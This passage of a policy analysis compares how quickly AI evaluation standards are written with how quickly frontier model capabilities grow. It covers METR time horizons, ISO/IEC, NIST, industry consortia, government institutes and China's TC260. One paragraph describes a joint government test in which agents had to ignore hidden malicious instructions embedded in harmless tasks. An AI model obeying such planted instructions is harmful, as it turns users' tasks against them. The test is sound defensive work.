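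METR's tasks have aged too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the first version of METR's measurements to March 2025. Fourteen months later, on 8 May 2026, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable, although it had already enlarged the task suite once. The November update added much longer tasks.

| Time | Standards work | Models and tests |
|---|---|---|
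| 7 weeks | | Median stay at the top of Epoch's index |
| 2 months | Comment period for NIST AI 800-2 | GPT-6 Astra's lead on the index |
| 3 to 4 months | | One doubling of METR's horizon, on recent estimates |
| Just under 6 months | From the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 to the second | ARC-AGI-3, from launch to 99.9% with one harness |
| 7 months | | One doubling of METR's horizon, on its first estimate |
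| 8 months | | SWE-bench Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3% |
| 10 months | Drafting of the EU's Code of Practice | |
| 14 months | | FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to 98% |
| 16 months | NIST's zero drafts pilot, from launch to the first full draft | |
| 18 months | ISO/IEC approval, if everyone uses the full time allowed | |
| 36 months | ISO/IEC's limit for reaching final approval | |
| 41 months | EN 18286, from request to citation | |
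| 4 to 5 years | ISO/IEC's AI risk management standard, according to Meserole | |

ISO and IEC's project on red-teaming was still at an early stage after 16 months. The math benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in less time.

### Growth during a standards process

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a standards process that takes T months. With a doubling time of four months, it would double nine times in a 36-month process, growing by a factor of 2⁹, or 512.

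| Process | Months | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST comment period | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Former 18-month ISO/IEC track | 18 | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| ISO/IEC limit | 36 | 512 times | 35 times |
| EN 18286 | 41 | About 1,200 times | 58 times |

For example, METR's usual scoring rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026. Multiplying that by 512 gives about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

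The 512-fold rise illustrates compounding and is not a forecast. METR's suite in mid-2026 couldn't have confirmed it, because the suite was unreliable above 16 hours. A 512-fold rise that ended at 16 hours would have to start below two minutes.

Small changes in the doubling time, d, also have a large effect on projected growth. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Over 36 months, that change raises projected growth from about 1,100 times to about 5,100 times. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated.

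*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found the doubling time fairly robust, with a change of less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth figures depend only on the doubling time, but even a 10% change in it matters over three years. Over a 36-month process, horizons would grow 1,024-fold with a doubling time of 3.6 months and 290-fold with one of 4.4 months.

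Equal multiples of a time horizon don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress over the same period also looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI reports that the index's top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would rise 42 points in 36 months, slightly more than the 37 points between o1-mini, an early reasoning model from that September, and Claude Fable 5.2.

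#### Real work and the METR trend

METR's tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier work. For its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. People therefore still have to write the tests that replace saturated ones. The update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and that growing difficulty is a reason not to read too much into the trend.

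In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He says the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's own figures partly support Naam. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so if the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam has good evidence that agents do much worse on real work, but these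 success rates don't show slow growth.

Growth could also speed up. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's wider conclusions about this acceleration because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

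### Which parts of a standard go out of date

Figures like these suggest that the parts of a standard that depend on how capable frontier models are will be obsolete on arrival, but other parts can last longer. For example, NIST's formula for the standard error gives a 70% score on 100 questions the same uncertainty whether the model dates from 2023 or 2026. People often extend the inference to whole standards, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists obsolescence among the challenges for AI governance.

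Committees can also update their text while drafting. On the old ISO/IEC tracks, a committee could still pick its tests a year before publication. Over that year, the horizon would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven.

The time after publication matters more than the time spent drafting. A first edition can stay unchanged for up to five years, and even with the slower doubling time, the horizon would grow about 380-fold in that period. A standard with a fixed set of tasks would go out of date even if the committee wrote it in a week.

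On these figures, vocabulary, management processes and reporting formats that allow new fields can stay current for the 18 to 36 months it takes to make a standard. Task sets usually go out of date sooner. Test methods and pass marks may or may not last that long, depending on what the committee ties them to.

| Content | Example | What makes it go out of date | Would it survive 18 to 36 months? |
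|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC Guide 2 | New kinds of system | Yes, with additions |
| Management process | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | New ways of using or releasing models | Yes |
| Reporting format | NIST's zero draft on documentation | New settings that affect results | Yes, if evaluators can add fields |
| Test method | METR's time-horizon method | Tasks too long for people to attempt | The statistics would, but the practical limits need review |
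| Task set | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Saturation, leaks and faults | Usually not |
| Pass mark | The 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act | Cheaper computing and better models | Only if it rests on acceptable harm |

#### Vocabulary and management processes

Guide 2 has lasted more than 20 years, but it defines terms for standards work, which changes slowly. AI terms are less settled, as the complaints to NIST about the definition of an incident show. A committee can add a missing definition, and the rest of the vocabulary stays usable.

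NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out two months before GPT-4. Three years later, many respondents to NIST's request for input on AI agents wanted to extend the framework rather than replace it. It has lasted partly because it contains little that a new model could make obsolete, but a company can follow it and still run a poor test.

#### Reporting formats

Templates like those in NIST's zero draft on documentation go out of date when developers introduce a setting they don't cover. Before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, a committee had little reason to include a field for reasoning effort. Two years later, that setting made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A general duty to report every setting that could materially affect the result would have covered reasoning effort, although evaluators might disagree about which other settings qualify.

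#### Test methods and task sets

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human completion time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR kept this method when it enlarged the task suite in January 2026, so the method has lasted longer than its first set of tasks. A standard could refine the method by using Fithian's alternative curve, without replacing the tasks.

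The practical limit on these tests is the need to compare models with people on the same tasks. A model that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches 16 hours after four doublings, which takes 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months (d = 4) and 28 months if it doubles every seven (d = 7). By then testers need tasks that take people days or weeks, and trying these out on enough people is expensive. A standard that fixed both the method and the tasks might therefore go out of date during the ISO/IEC process or soon after it.

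FrontierMath Tier 4 would have stopped being useful for ranking the best models before an 18-month process finished. Epoch's range of one to three years means that a few task sets could last through even a 36-month process, but a committee can't know in advance which ones. A saturated test can't show which of two leading models is better, but it can still show that a model has an ability, which may be all a regulator needs to require safeguards. A standard can require evaluators to check their tasks for saturation and leaks and replace any that fail, instead of naming a task set.

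#### Pass marks

NIST's drafts avoid pass marks. The closest example of one is the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, although it applies to training compute rather than a test result. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for three years, developers would be adding nearly 16 times as much capacity each quarter as they do now, and many more of them could probably cross the threshold. The threshold would then be a less reliable sign of which models are at the frontier.

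A pass mark based on how much harm people will accept doesn't go out of date when models improve. The Princeton researchers' reliability target for critical infrastructure, for example, depends on how much damage a failure does there, which a better model doesn't change. A committee could therefore spend 36 months agreeing on such a target, but evaluators would still need a current test to show whether a model meets it.

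## Faster routes through industry groups, government testers and shorter procedures

If a committee can't finish a set of tasks before models master it, a faster group could write the tasks instead. Roberts and Ziosi reached this view from 50 interviews, some of them with people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing bodies.

Their interviewees thought ISO's old timetables were too slow for language models. Some blamed part of the delay on efforts to include more people, because newcomers who couldn't attend regularly would reopen questions a committee had almost settled. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months, the length of the shortest ISO track, to become comfortable in the process.

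SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but delegates from the Global South often abstain. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A multinational can also place staff on several national committees, which weakens the rule of one vote per country. Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

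Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal bodies, but those bodies already have certification schemes and governments' trust, which help get standards that limit harm adopted. They also considered speeding the bodies up, but thought this would weaken the consensus rules and still be too slow. So they settled on dividing the work, with consortia and government institutes writing the detailed specifications.

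### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

The study is about fairness, but some of its findings should also apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, because committee timetables and the cost of attending meetings hardly depend on the subject. The two researchers chose fairness partly because it was a relatively mature policy area, so a newer subject is unlikely to be easier to standardize.

The findings about values carry over less well. One interviewee said a standard based on the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, would be illegal to use in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help someone build a biological weapon, though they may well disagree about how much risk to accept.

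The fairness study hardly addresses secrecy. The Canadian AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An open committee could write rules for a biology test, but its members couldn't all read the questions. The case for giving the questions to a smaller body is therefore stronger for dangerous capabilities than for fairness.

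### Industry groups and independent evaluators

MLCommons writes its benchmarks in working groups that outsiders can join without going through a national standards body. It announced its AI safety group in October 2023 and released the first full version of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, on 4 December 2024, a little over 13 months later. AILuminate gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, and other models grade the answers. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, but not how much it could help a skilled attacker.

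The citations in ISO/IEC 42119 are a small example of the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi want, because MLCommons can replace its prompts without another ISO/IEC ballot. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, on how to apply the management standard 42001, and wants 42003 to cover benchmarking throughout a system's life. It tells its members that "standards are made by those in the room", which also means that people who don't take part are left out.

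The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership, since it represents the developers themselves. It needs no national ballots, so it can publish as soon as its members agree. By September 2025 it had published four technical reports, on risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessments. The last (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate". Outside assessors, other developers and the public have no vote on that wording.

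The Frontier Model Forum would like some of this material to go into formal standards. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI to the planned zero draft on testing, and pointed to the forum's own reports as a record of current practice. NIST has good reason to read those reports, but if it copied the practices without asking evaluators and outside experts whether they were adequate, the habits of the forum's members could become an international norm.

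Independent evaluators have their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR and the research laboratory Transluce. It released its first shared standard, AEF-1, in late 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when an outsider tests a developer's model. The evaluator chooses which test to use. Evaluators can't require developers to accept the standard, though developers have no control over its text.

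Those conditions are needed because developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports. The paper also reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Several of its contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in better terms.

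### Government testers

NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, ran three joint tests in its first year. It held the first two in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the third, on AI agents, on 17 July 2025 (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The United States founded the network but isn't among the listed participants.

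For the fraud and leaks part, the institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. They took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and changed requests for instructions into requests for action, so "write instructions to do x" became "do x". All the tools were simulated. Two other models judged what the agents did, and people checked the judgements.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of the cases, and were usually more lenient. The highest pass rates in any language were about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. These rates depend on what counts as a pass. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it refused a harmless task that contained a hidden malicious instruction. To pass, it had to do the harmless task and ignore the malicious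 instruction. A tester interested only in preventing harm would have passed an agent that refused everything.

In the cybersecurity part, the testers varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, and the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A standards committee needs this sort of evidence to decide which settings to specify, though two models are too few for a general rule.

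The institutes were slower to agree on written guidance. They discussed automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions on 13 February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). NAAIMES published the full guide in July, about seven months after the meeting. It leaves out tests of agents and refers readers to other documents, although the joint exercise on that subject had taken place a year earlier. UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

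The network can also feed its work into formal standards, though Roberts and Ziosi had found the links between government institutes and standards committees weak. Singapore led a joint test and proposed Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, on testing generative AI. In February 2026, Singapore official Lee Wan Sie hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year, according to *Setting the Rules* (2026), Digital Watch's record of a panel at the AI summit in India. Part 8 was still at an early stage in June.

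#### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's testing agreements are contracts, so the centre and the developer can decide what happens without a committee. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and published their findings on 19 November. They published results for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release.

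This route produces findings about a new frontier model faster than any other described here. But a finding about one model doesn't give other testers a rule to follow, and outsiders can't check how the contract limited the work. The government can also stop publication, as officials reportedly did in mid-2026. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to evaluate models that anyone can download. NIST lists a CAISI evaluation of several DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek had no say over its timing or scope.

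#### Tests on hidden data

NIST's testbed programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), is closer to a permanent test service. Organisations can submit unpublished data along with a task, and developers can volunteer models for testing. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty.

The road map of 24 July 2026 sets out four phases that should eventually expand the programme to hundreds of tasks, but it gives no dates. NIST launched the programme with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). None of them measures dangerous capabilities. The same arrangement could suit tests that do, because it lets NIST hold sensitive questions, but a developer that expected a bad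 result could choose not to volunteer.

| Route | Who decides | An output and its timing | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Working groups | AILuminate 1.0, about 13 months after the group was announced | People without the time or technical skill |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Four reports by September 2025 | Other developers, evaluators and the public |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluators | AEF-1, late 2025 | Developers and the public |
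| NAAIMES | Government institutes | Guide to automated evaluations, about 7 months after the San Diego meeting | Countries outside the network, including China and India |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI and one developer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet results, 4 weeks after release | Everybody else |
| AITE | NIST, with those who supply data | Three tests at launch in July 2026 | People affected by risks that nobody has submitted a test for |

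### Shorter procedures inside the formal bodies

Formal bodies have quicker procedures of their own. Each saves time by leaving out a stage at which somebody could have objected.

| Procedure | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC technical specification | The committee's members approve the text in one ballot | The enquiry among all national bodies |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) submission | A recognised outside organisation submits a finished text for a national vote | Drafting and comments in the committee |
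| Workshop agreement | The people who join a workshop agree on the text | The vote by national bodies |
| ETSI technical specification | A committee of ETSI's members approves the text | The national enquiry and vote that a European Standard needs |

The PAS route works well for a document that many people already use. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. A frontier evaluation method would first have to become widely used outside ISO, and by then its tasks might be out of date.

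ISO and IEC also have a fast-track procedure that sends an existing standard straight to a national vote. Roberts and Ziosi warn that both shortcuts increase the risk of corporate capture because fewer people scrutinise the text. The best-known dispute was over Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for office documents. Ecma, an industry standards body, submitted a text of about 6,000 pages in December 2006. The draft failed in September 2007, when only 53% of the P-members that voted were in favour and 26% of all votes were negative. Ecma proposed changes, and the draft passed the next spring with 75% in favour and 14% against. Four countries appealed without success.

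The voting thresholds stopped the first version. But few national bodies could have examined 6,000 pages properly in the time they had, and the critics who thought Microsoft had pushed the text through never accepted the result. A short test specification would be easier to check.

Workshop agreements suit a new method that one group wants to try out. ISO and CEN both publish them, review them after three years and withdraw them after six at most. Anyone can join the workshop, but the agreement represents only its participants.

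ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has companies as direct members. Britain published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December after national bodies had voted. Eleven months is very quick for a European Standard, and it helped that the British government had already consulted on the text. The document sets baseline security practices but includes no method for measuring what a frontier model can do.

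The EU has been wary of giving companies so much influence. In 2022 it changed the law so that only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This is one reason the standards for the AI Act don't come through ETSI's quicker procedures.

### China's two-step method

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft of its security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023 and gave people two weeks to comment. The final technical document, TC260-003, came out on 29 February 2024, less than five months after the draft. The committee then turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

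The process took about 25 months from the first draft to the national standard's entry into force, compared with 41 for Europe's EN 18286. More importantly, companies had a usable document for the last 20 of those 25 months.

TC260-003 also sets pass marks, which NIST has avoided. A provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw a sample from it, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The provider writes the questions and has to keep them up to date, so the test can change while the pass marks stay the same. But two providers with the same score may have used very different questions.

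The committee could agree on numbers quickly partly because the state had already decided what counts as unacceptable, including political content. Chinese technology companies helped with the work, but independent campaigners had no role like that of the groups that commented on NIST's drafts. Another country could likewise issue a quick technical document and then a formal standard, without copying the censorship. It would still need someone with the authority to choose the first numbers, and would have to accept that those numbers might be wrong.

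### The internet precedent

Supporters of faster bodies often cite the internet. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for computer networks, and published the reference model in 1984. Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US government developed TCP/IP, and their network, ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. The government required federal agencies to buy OSI products from 1990 but dropped the requirement in 1995, after TCP/IP had clearly become the dominant standard.

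Unlike ISO, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which took over the development of TCP/IP, let people take part as individuals, held no national votes and made its documents free to read. Its chairs looked for "rough consensus", and a specification could reach the last stages only after independent teams had built versions that worked together. OSI's committees tried to settle much of the design before anyone had used it. Simcoe's data show that the IETF also slowed down when companies joined in large numbers, so part of its early speed came from having less money at stake.

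Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the precedent applies to AI, because the internet's standards connected products. On the panel that Digital Watch recorded, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip maker Qualcomm similarly said that a telecoms company can't ship a product that doesn't meet the standard, whereas AI safety standards tend to come after the products.

The IETF has also written standards that limit harm. In May 2000 it published BCP 38, which recommends that network operators block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address. Attackers use forged addresses to flood other people's systems. The operator pays for the filter, and the benefit goes mostly to people on other networks. The recommendation was short, technically sound and free to read, but many networks still didn't follow it two decades later.

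An evaluation standard is much more like BCP 38 than TCP/IP. A faster standards body could produce a better text sooner, but developers would still need a reason to use it. Evaluation standards can still use the IETF's practice of trying things out first. Before a test method became a standard, two independent teams could run it on the same model and check whether their results agreed, much as the institutes did when they compared settings in their joint exercise.

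### Capture, conflicting documents and legitimacy

The most obvious objection to industry groups is capture, since the members of the Frontier Model Forum decide what its reports recommend and would bear the cost of stricter recommendations. The usual reply is that large companies also dominate formal committees, and the interviews support this. Still, the formal process gives consumer groups rights they don't have against a private report. They can object through their national body and appeal on procedure, though they rarely have the staff to do so.

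Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body write the rules for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. American financial auditors already work under a similar arrangement. The proposal would give the public some control without sending every change to a legislature or an international ballot, but the body would still depend on others to develop the tests.

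More bodies also produce more documents. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of over 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and say that firms don't know which ones to follow. With so many available, a developer can choose the least demanding. It helps when bodies refer to and build on each other's documents, as NAAIMES did by basing its guide on NIST's draft. Some competition is also useful while nobody knows which method is best, but it is much less useful once a law, such as California's, requires companies to follow "industry-consensus best practices" without specifying whose.

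*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, describes a trade-off between speed and legitimacy. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a body as broad as SC 42 the opposite ratings. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern fits the dates above.

The brief suggests that the like-minded group could set safety thresholds. But a threshold determines how much risk everyone has to live with, including people in countries that had no part in setting it, so it needs broad agreement more than most standards do. A small group seems better suited to writing the test, which others can check against their own results and replace if it fails.

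### Whether developers follow any of these texts

It is hard to tell which developers have adopted which standards, and Roberts and Ziosi note that there are no public data on this. Their clearest case of adoption is ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and others have started to use. A Frontier Model Forum report describes what its members already do, so their compliance with it would be weak evidence that it influenced them. When MLCommons or an institute tests a model, the developer may not have changed its own testing.

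Developers have at least started to take formal standards more seriously. By February 2026 OpenAI had a head of AI standards, Esther Tetruashvily, who spoke on the panel in India. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the same panel that her company had not invested much in standards before but now treated them as a top priority. Barnhart said this was because regulators had referred to standards that didn't exist yet, and the company needed them to comply.

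China offers the strongest evidence that companies use quickly written standards. TC260-003 was nominally voluntary, but providers of public chatbots had to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, and officials used the document as a guide. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered nationally. These registrations show that companies will follow a quickly written technical document when they can't launch otherwise, but they don't prove that each service passed a rigorous test, since providers set their own questions.

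Outsiders could learn a good deal about how developers use the Western texts from the reports that developers publish with new models. A developer that followed AEF-1 or NIST's draft practices could name the document and version it used and list any departures from it.
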